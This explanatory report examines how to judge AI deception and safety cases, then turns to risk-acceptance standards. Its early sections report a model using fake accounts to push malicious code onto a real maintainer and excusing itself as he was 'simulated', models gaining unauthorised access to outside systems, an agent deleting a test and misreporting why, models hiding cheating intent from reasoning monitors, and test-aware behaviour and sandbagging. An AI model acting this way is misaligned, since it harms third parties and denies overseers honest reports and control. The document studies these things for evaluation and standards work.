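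Even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 25 out of 25 replays. By the 3/n formula, the 95% upper limit on how often it would stop under those conditions is about 12%. In separate trials, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the situation instead of letting it continue. Once it had about four clarifications, it said more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. When the researchers added a section to the summary explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. The explicit prohibition therefore stopped it far more often than evidence that it was about to harm someone.

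Most of the other models in the main comparison also attacked in conditions where they said a real person would be harmed. However, this result depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. A laboratory that asked only one of these questions could report a problem that a laboratory asking only the other would miss.

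The researchers also listed 15 kinds of invalid justification that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 pointed out that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes cited dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial, even though the year was 2026. Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than any other model tested, including less capable Anthropic models, and all of them favoured continuing. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its tasks, but they didn't have enough information about its training to check.

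Calling a justification invalid takes expert judgment. The instruction file is some evidence about whether the maintainer was simulated, unless such files are equally common in real and staged projects. If they were three times as common in staged projects, the file would be weak evidence that the maintainer was simulated, but far too weak to justify an attack. Researchers could improve this part of the analysis by counting how often real projects contain such files.

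The table separates what the logs and replays establish from what people infer from them.

| Established | Inferred |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 created several accounts and used them to press the maintainer | It aimed to make the maintainer think they belonged to different people |
| It wrote that the maintainer was simulated | It had reached that conclusion and was not just making an excuse |
| It attacked in 25 of 25 replays despite 16 clarifications | Evidence of harm had little influence on its actions |
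| It answered, when asked, that a real person would come to harm | It had registered the danger while it was attacking |

The inference about the fake accounts is strong because other explanations are hard to find. The inference that Mythos 5 had noticed the danger is much weaker, because a direct question may make a model consider something it had ignored while working. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from inattention, which would still be dangerous but would not meet Summerfield and colleagues' definition of deception.

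### When a model recognises a test

The AI Security Institute considers testing whether models will misbehave "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing what they can do. One reason is that a model may recognise the test and act differently. It may attack people it would otherwise leave alone if its reasoning treats them as simulated, or behave better than usual if its reasoning suggests that testers are looking for misconduct.

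Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of both problems in a larger evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and none for Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5. But GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of its runs, so the 32% may overstate how often it would do this on the real internet. Anthropic's newer models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, so their zero or near-zero rates may understate the danger. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement.

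A good test result is weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere if the model suspected it was being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in all 300 runs of a test. The 3/n formula gives an upper limit of 1% on its rate of misconduct. But if the model suspected a test in 270 of those runs, only the other 30 show how it behaves when it doesn't, and the upper limit for that behavior is 10%. If it suspected a test in every run, the results provide no upper limit on its rate of misconduct when it doesn't suspect one.

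Awareness is also hard to measure. While it was working, Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test. When the researchers asked afterwards what the evaluation was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers. The model may have already suspected this without writing it down, or the question may have prompted the suspicion.

AISI recommends that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes its surroundings as simulated. This is sensible because Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated. OpenAI also found signs of such reasoning in 0.76% of the internal traffic it examined from real use. But a simulated attack gives only an uncertain estimate of how often a model would attack a real person.

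### What happens when training targets the evidence

Much of the evidence about intent comes from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting or answering. This reasoning can be incomplete even when nobody has tried to change it. Summerfield and colleagues cite research in which hints frequently changed models' answers, but the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 20% to 30% of cases.

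Training can make the reasoning even less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues penalised models during training for written reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The models learned to hide the intention but still cheated, so anyone who counted only open admissions would have seen an improvement.

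Baker and colleagues therefore recommend against putting strong pressure on a model's written reasoning during training. A standard could prohibit such pressure, but a developer might still apply it by mistake, so developers would also have to check what their training actually rewards and report any pressure on the reasoning. The same problem could affect a published test of deception if developers trained their models to pass it.

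### How far do reviewers agree?

Even with complete logs, someone has to classify the transcripts. Suppose two reviewers read the same 200 transcripts and each flags ten as deceptive, but they have only five in common. They agree on those five and on the 185 that neither flagged, so they agree on 95% of the transcripts.

This sounds impressive, but two reviewers who each flagged 5% of the transcripts at random would also agree most of the time:

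0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. If each reviewer had flagged 100 transcripts and they had still disagreed about ten, they would again have agreed on 95%, but kappa would have been 0.90. Percent agreement is therefore not very informative when deception is rare. It is more useful to know that, of the 15 transcripts at least one reviewer flagged, both flagged only five.

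A rubric, a set of written instructions with examples, can help if the reviewers have been applying different definitions. One may have counted misleading omissions while the other counted only false statements. They may also have disagreed about whether to count lies in a story the user had asked for. Suppose a rubric settles eight of the ten disagreements, so that both reviewers now flag four of those eight transcripts and clear the other four. Agreement then rises to 99% and kappa to about 0.89.

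The remaining two cases might be like the agent that deleted a test and wrote that the test was out of date. A rubric could require reviewers to accept every such explanation, or to reject them all. Either rule would produce perfect agreement, but reviewers would know no more about why the agent deleted the test. High agreement therefore does not establish that a rubric measures deception.

### When the grader is a model

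Developers increasingly use AI models as reviewers because there are too many transcripts for people to read. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after learning that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in other tests. A first scan selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to review the same 9.2 million at one minute each.

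The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. This is good evidence that the search could detect similar incidents. It is weaker evidence about kinds of misconduct that Claude might not recognise, because nobody knew of any examples to test the search on.

Two copies of the same model will often agree, so their kappa may be high even when both are wrong. The risk is greater when the grader resembles the model it is grading, because a model that accepts a bad excuse while doing a task may also accept it when grading. Järviniemi and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to run the simulated scenarios and classify the results, and also tested it. They cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in an earlier incident, because Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning made its actions look justified.

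Evaluators can reduce this risk by using graders from different developers and having people check a random sample, including transcripts that no grader flagged. They could also have one grader read only the actions and another read the reasoning as well. If only the grader that read the reasoning cleared a transcript, a person should examine the explanation. AISI's open-source tool Transect helps evaluators check their interpretations against the transcript.

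### How courts find intent

Courts also have to decide what someone intended without being able to observe it. In the English case *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it, or does not care whether it is true. Few defendants admit this, so judges and juries usually infer it from the circumstances. For example, a seller who hid an engineer's report of damage before describing a house as sound probably knew the description was false.

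Rules of evidence limit how courts decide whether someone meant to deceive. In American federal courts, prosecutors cannot use a defendant's earlier frauds to argue that he is a dishonest person, but they may be able to use them to show that his latest false statement was not a mistake. In a criminal trial, an expert can explain the evidence but cannot testify that the defendant had the intent the crime requires. Only the jury, or the judge if there is no jury, can make that finding.

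How sure people must be that a model was deceptive depends on the consequences of that finding. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while most civil claims need only be more likely true than not. People could likewise require less evidence to monitor a model more closely than to withdraw it permanently.

American law also has a doctrine of wilful blindness, which covers conduct that resembles motivated reasoning. A court can treat a defendant as knowing a fact if he believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. But this requires evidence of both a belief and a deliberate choice, and neither is easy to establish for Mythos 5.

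AI evaluators can rerun events with a single fact changed, which gives them a great advantage over courts. But jurors have some sense of what human actions usually mean, because they have spent their lives among other people. Nobody has comparable experience with AI models, and what people learn about one model may not apply to the next.

### What a standard could specify

A standard could require developers to keep complete logs, including the exact version of the model, its instructions, the results from its tools and its unedited reasoning. After a serious incident, evaluators would replay the run at least a set number of times, change one thing at a time and publish the changes. They would include a control in which the model had nothing to gain by misleading people. If they questioned the model, they would word each question in several ways.

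At least two reviewers would classify the results separately, using the same rubric and without knowing which version of the task each transcript came from. Evaluators would report every run as well as the memorable excerpts, along with the reviewers' level of agreement (kappa), the raw counts and how often the model suspected a test. If they had to keep transcripts confidential, they could share them with outside reviewers, as AISI is doing with METR for the transcripts of the July incident.

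Two laboratories that followed these rules should get similar figures for how often a model misleads people and under what conditions. They could still disagree about intent. One might conclude that the model registered the truth and hid it, and the other that the model never considered it. The rules could require them to explain which evidence supports each conclusion and what would change their minds, but would not show which conclusion was right.

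Some decisions do not require a finding of intent. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against an advertisement that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them, without proving that the advertiser meant to mislead anyone. A standard could similarly require a developer to stop using the billing agent if the agent's reports were misleading in more than a stated share of replays. The developer would still have to judge whether the agent meant to mislead before relying on its account of why it deleted the test.

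## Can confidence in a safety case be calculated?

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to combine the results of capability tests, red-teaming and checks for deception. A safety case is an argument from these results to a conclusion, such as "deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Anyone acting on that conclusion will want to know how sure its authors are, and some engineers have tried to calculate this confidence as a probability.

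### The parts of a safety case

In a common notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, authors start with a main claim and break it into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. They use arguments to explain why the evidence is good enough, or why the smaller claims together establish the larger one. A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to argue in this way that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. The invented example below applies the same approach to a small model. Its main claim is that a person with basic programming skills could not use the model to break into a company's network and copy its customer records.

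| Supporting claim | Basis | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker would need the model to find and exploit a flaw in the company's software | Estimated by security experts | The model could instead help trick an employee into revealing a password |
| The test tasks are no harder than this step in a real attack | Estimated | Real networks contain helpful clues that the tasks leave out |
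| The model solved none of 60 tasks | Measured | The automatic grader rejected correct solutions |
| Testers got as much out of the model as an attacker could | Assumed | Better tools would raise the score |
| The model did not fail on purpose | Assumed | It recognised the test |
| Attackers' tools will not improve enough to matter within six months | Assumed | Someone releases a better hacking program |

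Only one of the six claims is a measurement. The 3/n formula converts it into an upper limit of 5%, at 95% confidence, on the model's success rate at similar tasks. The other five claims connect that limit to a real attack.

Defeaters work in different ways. A demonstration of the model breaking into a network would show that the main claim is false. A faulty grader would make the evidence unreliable. If the tasks were harder than a real attack, the score could be accurate and still not support the conclusion.

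The defeater about better tools has a precedent. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them after several attempts.

The example is an inability argument, because it relies on the model being unable to do harm. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, expected early safety cases to use such arguments but doubted that they would remain the main kind. Some models have since beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, so their developers can no longer plausibly claim that these models are bad at hacking. The developers need a control argument instead, in which they accept that a model could do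 harm but claim that safeguards would stop it.

Assurance 2.0 is a method for building and checking safety cases. Its creators, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), explain in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that the people writing a case first make sure that the conclusion follows from the claims, and only then put numbers on their confidence. In the example, the conclusion doesn't yet follow, because the case is missing the claim that exploiting a software flaw is the only way in. The writers would have to add that claim and defend it.

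They then look for defeaters. Until they answer a defeater, they must treat the claim it affects, and every claim that relies on that claim, as unsupported. If a small doubt remains, they must assess the risk it poses and explicitly accept it. The aim is a case so thorough that no credible new information would change the decision. They estimate probabilities only after completing these steps.

### The case for numbers

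Words such as "likely" mean different things to different people. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, which officials had judged to have a "fair chance" of success. People interpreted the phrase differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure.

Calculating confidence can also help a developer decide which doubt to investigate first. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to part of a cyber safety case. The claim was that a developer could take a model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack, with one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. Using made-up probabilities, they calculated 17% confidence in the whole claim. Resolving a doubt about detection raised this to 25%, while resolving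 one about whether executives would shut the model down raised it to 20%. If the two investigations cost the same, the developer should probably start with detection.

But numbers can also hide doubts. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers were seriously worried about how its rubber seals would perform in the cold. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that did not reflect this uncertainty.

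### Ten claims at 95%

Suppose a safety case needs ten claims to be true, and its authors are 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If nobody knows how the claims are related, the probability that all ten are true could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. Out of 100 equally likely possibilities, each claim is false in five. At worst, no two claims are false in the same possibility, so all ten are true in only 50 of the 100. At best, all ten are false in the same five possibilities and true in the other 95.

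Claims in a real case often share some of their doubt. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the model failed its tests on purpose, which would make all ten claims false, and that the remaining doubt about each claim is independent. The probability that all ten are true is then:

0.96 × (0.95/0.96)¹⁰ ≈ 0.86

If the chance of deliberate failure is 1% instead, the same calculation gives about 66%. The authors are 95% sure of each claim in both versions, so the difference of 20 points comes entirely from their judgment about how much doubt the claims share. They seldom have data to settle this. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a worked case and lists as one of its defeaters that two of the claims rest on the same kind of substitute test. If that kind of test is misleading, both claims could be wrong.

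A result of 60% describes how well the argument supports its conclusion. It does not mean that there is a 40% chance of an attack. If the testers used poor tools, their argument fails, but the model may still be unable to break into the network.

Even so, high confidence is hard to reach this way. Barrett and colleagues' seven-day claim rested on seven probabilities, and each would have to be about 99.3% for the total to reach 95%. A full safety case contains many more. Being more thorough also lowers the total, because each added necessary claim with any doubt attached reduces it, even if the authors had previously taken that claim for granted.

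In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending their two simplest formulas for general use, partly because these formulas give very low confidence figures for almost any large argument. They now choose a formula based on how the claims support the conclusion. The table shows how much that choice changes the result for three claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

| How the claims support the conclusion | Confidence |
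|---|---|
| All three must be true, and nothing is known about dependence | At least 55% |
| All three must be true, and they are independent | 61% |
| All three must be true, and each becomes more likely if the earlier ones are true | 76% in their example |
| Each covers a separate and equally important part of the risk | 85% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, but they all rule out the same doubts | 90% |
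| Each supports the whole conclusion, and their weaknesses are independent | 99.7% |

Some of these choices are easy. A developer cannot shut a model down in response to an attack that it hasn't detected, so the seven-day claim needs every step to succeed. Deciding whether two tests of hacking ability have independent weaknesses is much harder. A developer that wrongly assumes they do could calculate near certainty from two mediocre tests.

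### Do the calculations work?

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques for calculating confidence. They found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. Most proposers had supported their technique with a single example that gave a plausible answer. When Graydon and Holloway varied these examples, nine techniques gave implausible answers. The other three had no suitable example to vary.

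One technique combined evidence about separate hazards into a score from 0 to 1. With good evidence about all 21 hazards, a system scored 0.80. When the evidence about one hazard became strongly unfavourable, the score fell only to 0.77. Graydon and Holloway then counted 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, and the score dropped to 0.08 even though the system and the evidence had not changed.

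With another technique, reducing confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 85% to 0.1% lowered confidence that the system was safe only from 89% to 86%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they would never calculate a figure for such cases, because the bad evidence would already have made the argument unsound. This is a good answer to these examples, but it does not show that the figures for sound arguments are accurate. Graydon and Holloway wanted experiments or historical studies. Researchers could check whether different engineers get similar figures for the same argument, and whether systems with higher figures have fewer accidents. The second check would be very difficult for frontier AI, which has few published safety cases and no record of catastrophes to compare them with.

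People who work with safety cases are also sceptical. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

Barrett and colleagues likewise concluded that a trustworthy overall figure would be very hard to get, but they found the exercise useful. For example, to make the seven-day claim logically complete, they had to state that each step would begin as soon as the previous one ended, which lets a reviewer ask what happens over a weekend. They recommend using the numbers to compare versions of an argument rather than as an absolute measure of confidence.

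### Fifty experts from one model

The calculations also need a probability for each basic claim. One way to get these is the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues did not have time to recruit experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They gave each copy a role, such as economist or policy analyst.

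Each copy estimated a probability, saw the group's answers and estimated again. The procedure ended after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed less between rounds.

Barrett and colleagues first tested this on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All were posted after the model's training data ended, and their answers were already known. The model's forecasts were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters, meaning that events it rated at, say, 70% came closer to happening 70% of the time. This is encouraging, but a forecaster can be well calibrated without being very informative. Someone who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated where it rains on 30% of days.

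They then asked the model how likely eight defeaters in the cyber safety case were to hold. Its estimates for seven of them were between 62% and 73%, including the possibilities that serious attacks might go undisclosed and that evaluators under pressure might choose biased tasks. The estimate for the eighth, that a model would scheme to get around the training used to test it, was only 19%. Over ten repetitions of the whole procedure, the estimates for each defeater had a standard deviation of only four to seven percentage points.

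This consistency is useful because an outsider can repeat the procedure and check that the developer did not pick an expert with a convenient opinion, but it doesn't show that the estimates are right. Graydon and Holloway point out that a technique that always reports "medium" confidence is perfectly repeatable. The 50 copies may also share the same mistakes, whatever their job titles, just as copies of a model used as graders may. Giving more weight to steady answers does not correct mistakes that the model makes consistently.

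The Metaculus test is only indirect evidence about the defeaters, because skill at forecasting public events may not carry over to judging a company's safety procedures. A better test would have different models and human specialists answer security questions whose answers later became known.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot pipe, a danger created by design changes decades earlier. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before.

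The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the accident for the British government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without properly checking BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

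A confidence calculation would probably not have helped. People who took the aircraft's safety for granted would have assigned high probabilities to the claims, and the formula would have produced a reassuring result.

Haddon-Cave recommended shorter safety cases, written with the people who operate the equipment, and proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors would look for danger instead of trying to prove safety. He also wanted a regulator independent of the people running the aircraft. Appointing an independent adviser had not been enough, because the adviser did not challenge the work.

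Seriously challenging a safety case can uncover serious problems. Barrett and colleagues cite a missile defence system whose outside reviewers discovered that it might launch a missile by accident. One person involved partly credited the reviewers' different mindset, since they were not trying to confirm that the system was safe.

### An outside review of an AI safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The company claimed that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its situation to do so, and cited tests suggesting that Gemini lacked them.

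*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports on a review that took about four months of combined working time. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually clear argument, but found that it had not defined "severe harm", so they had to supply their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether the company had used the safety case to make any decision.

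The reviewers then looked for cases of severe harm that had not required stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 bad software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. These accidents show that ordinary oversight can miss a very damaging change, though not that a saboteur could avoid detection. DeepMind's argument relied on ordinary oversight being effective against all but the most skilled people.

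The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's tasks, and weakly supported the claim that it lacked dangerous abilities in real use. They gave no probabilities because the inputs would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The main dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing, and a more precise overall estimate would not have settled it.

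Some of their criticisms reflect their choice of method, Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped create and DeepMind had not set out to follow. But the undefined terms would be a problem under any method.

Other published work is also at an early stage. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), by researchers at the AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, outlines how a company might argue that an AI agent could not leak its confidential data. A red team would modify the agent to try to steal data, and the developer would measure whether its safeguards stopped the agent. The argument also requires the safeguards to work as well in real use as in the test. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* develops DeepMind's argument into a case that relies more on control. Several defeaters that would be fatal to an inability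 argument alone are less serious for this case, but some remain unresolved, and the paper describes the case as too immature for confidence figures. Anthropic's risk reports, which METR has reviewed, serve a similar purpose to safety cases.

### Declaring the assumptions

In an earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart proposed that regulators require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. These include the assumptions that testers have thought of every important threat, that the test tasks resemble real ones, and that the model has shown its full ability. A developer that could not adequately justify its assumptions would have to stop development.

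The proposal can reveal that a claim about one part of a company's work depends on another part. Suppose testers can retrain a model to bring out its hacking skills, while attackers can only send it messages. The testers may then be right that they have found everything an attacker could. But if someone steals the model, attackers can retrain it too, so the claim about testing also depends on the company's security. Having to declare this assumption would require the developer to describe how it protects the model.

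Barnett and Thiergart are pessimistic about how many assumptions developers can justify. They argue that failed tests cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do, though they accept that sufficiently skilled evaluators could in principle assess the risk of misuse. They are right that failed tests don't prove a limit, but a regulator can sometimes act on evidence short of proof, such as a weak model's failure at even the simplest tasks after thorough elicitation. A regulator can easily require developers to declare their assumptions, but deciding whether the justification is good enough takes expert judgment.

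### What a standard could fix

Notation is the easiest part of a safety case to standardize. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety arguments, has a published community standard. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 specifies what an assurance case (the broader term for a safety case) must contain, but not how good the contents must be.

A standard for AI safety cases could require more specific contents, as UL 4600 does for self-driving cars. Developers would have to state which decision the case supports, which harms it covers, and which version of the model they assessed, including its tools and safeguards. They would also have to state who will use the model, when the case expires, and what findings would invalidate it sooner. They would label each supporting claim with a term such as "measured", "estimated" or "assumed".

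A standard could also specify the steps of a review. Reviewers would write their own list of ways the model might cause harm before reading the developer's, which could otherwise limit their thinking. They would have access to confidential evidence, try to show that the model was unsafe, and publish their main objections with the developer's replies. They would also have to record which evidence they had personally examined, to avoid another failure like the Nimrod safety case.

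For each defeater, the developer would record whether it was open, answered or accepted as a remaining doubt, with the reasons and the name of the person who accepted it. No claim could count as supported while a defeater against it was open. The standard could also limit the number of minor doubts, since Bloomfield and Rushby note that ten might be tolerable but 100 would not be. Someone would still have to judge whether a doubt was minor and how much risk the main claim should allow.

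If developers chose to report a probability, the standard could require them to show how it changed under different assumptions about dependence. A developer with the ten-claim case would report a range from 50% to 95% and explain why it preferred any single figure within that range. Setting a minimum, such as 95%, would be a mistake at present. A developer could meet it by leaving out doubtful claims or by treating similar tests as independent, while a more honest competitor would fail.

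## Can a standard say how much risk is acceptable?

A safety case can support an estimate of how much risk remains, but someone still has to decide whether that much is acceptable. CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (May 2026), requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

### What the draft fixes

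The draft supports the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. It defines risk by the likelihood and severity of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider, the company that puts an AI system on the market, needs a policy for setting its criteria for acceptable risk. The provider then identifies hazards, estimates the risks, reduces them and compares the remaining risk with those criteria. It must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use, and keep reviewing the risks for as long as the system exists.

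Suppose two companies sell software that sorts emergency calls. One accepts at most one missed heart attack in 1,000, and the other accepts one in 10,000. Both criteria are objective because anyone with the test results can check them, so both companies could conform to the draft. But the draft also tells providers to take account of the state of the art, meaning generally accepted good practice. If most competing products missed only one in 10,000, the first company would find its criterion harder to defend.

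Providers need criteria for each residual risk and separate criteria for the overall residual risk, because small risks add up. If a system has 40 separate faults, each of which seriously injures one user in 100,000, together they seriously injure about one user in 2,500.

Fundamental rights are harder to put in these terms. The draft has an annex on setting criteria for interference with rights, but it is "informative", meaning it contains guidance and no requirements. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) explains why a firm rule would be difficult to write. Someone has to choose which idea of fairness to measure, how to add up different kinds of harm, and how much of the total to accept. Equality and privacy laws leave many of these questions to judges, who decide particular cases after the event, but a provider needs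 an answer before it sells the product. European law also allows no balancing for a few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, so setting an acceptable rate of violations for them would make no sense.

The draft could still change. National standards bodies have been collecting comments on it, and the Finnish body, SFS (2026), closed its comment period on 9 July. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 November as the deadline for comments on the German and English version, and it still lists the document as a draft and reports no result. If the vote is positive, the standards bodies can publish the text without the usual second vote, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). A page selling the draft, iTeh's *AI Risk Management*, forecasts publication on 30 March 2027. That would give providers about eight months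 before the first of the AI Act's postponed rules on high-risk systems apply.

### The medical device model

The drafters took the sentence about acceptable risk levels from ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, and changed only "manufacturers" to "providers". AAMI's *Medical devices—Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), the American edition of that standard, explains that people value the same risk differently depending on the benefits they expect. Their view may also depend on whether they chose the risk, whether they could have avoided it, and whether it falls on vulnerable people. A patient with a failing heart may accept a risk from an implant that would be unacceptable from a contact lens, so a single risk limit for all devices would be too strict for some and too lax for others.

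The same reasoning applies to AI, which has even more varied uses. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) argues that a general standard cannot set meaningful thresholds for every sector. A miss rate that is acceptable in a content filter can be unacceptable in a tool for diagnosing disease. The paper proposes that general standards specify the methods and separate documents for each sector set the thresholds. For example, a document on clinical software could set the minimum share of sick patients that a tool must detect.

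This would solve the problem of variety, but each sector's committee would still have to decide how many missed patients to accept. Medical devices also come with checks that many AI systems lack. AAMI leaves the decision to use a device in a particular procedure to doctors and patients, who can weigh the risk against the benefit to that patient. A job applicant usually has no say in whether an employer uses AI to screen applications. Makers of riskier medical devices normally have to convince an outside body that their products are safe, while most providers of high-risk AI systems assess their own conformity, as Orwat and colleagues point out.

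### Britain's limits for nuclear risk

Some regulators put numbers on acceptable risk. Aviation authorities have their one-in-a-billion target. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives these figures "per plant-year", but the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses them for the chance that a particular person dies in a given year because of an accident at the site. If a plant exposed each of 50,000 neighbours to a risk of 1 in 10,000, it would cause an average of five deaths a year. A limit of one death per 10,000 plant-years would be 50,000 times as strict.

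The figures came out of a public inquiry into a proposed power station, Sizewell B. In 1987 the lawyer who led it, Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then regulated nuclear safety, publish guidance on how much risk was tolerable. HSE issued a document for public discussion in 1988 and revised it in 1992. The document compared nuclear risks with familiar ones, such as a British person's yearly chance of dying in a road accident, which was roughly 1 in 10,000. HSE distinguished "tolerable" from "acceptable". People may tolerate a risk they don't consider negligible if it brings some benefit and they trust somebody to keep it under control.

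ONR's inspectors treat the two figures as targets, not legal limits. The main legal duty is to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). An English court explained the idea in 1949, in a case about a miner killed when an underground roadway collapsed. An employer can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

Suppose 5,000 people live near a plant, and a new valve would halve each person's yearly risk from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100,000. Over 40 years the valve would prevent this many deaths on average:

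5,000 × (1/50,000 − 1/100,000) × 40 = 2

British officials value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so the benefit is about £4 million. The operator should clearly install the valve if it costs £5 million and clearly need not at £400 million. At £20 million, the answer depends on what counts as "grossly" disproportionate, and the law sets no ratio. The numerical targets therefore settle only the extreme cases, and engineers and inspectors have to judge the rest one by one.

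### How could anyone choose the number?

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed working out which risks are acceptable from the ones people already live with, a method known as revealed preference. He compared the deaths per hour of various activities with their estimated benefits in dollars. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times as high from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from ones imposed on them, such as electricity generation. He also found that the accepted risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

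Other researchers reanalysed Starr's data and got quite different relationships. A more basic problem is that people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. HSE's comparison with road accidents has a similar weakness, since people who drive to work have not agreed to an equal risk from a power station.

Another approach, called expressed preference, is to ask people directly. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 people in Oregon about 30 activities and technologies. They considered the existing risks of many of these too high, which suggests that Starr was wrong to treat existing risks as accepted ones. But answers can depend heavily on the wording. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% of people chose a health programme that would save 200 of 600 patients for certain over a gamble with the same average result.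 When the researchers described the same programme as letting 400 die, only 22% chose it.

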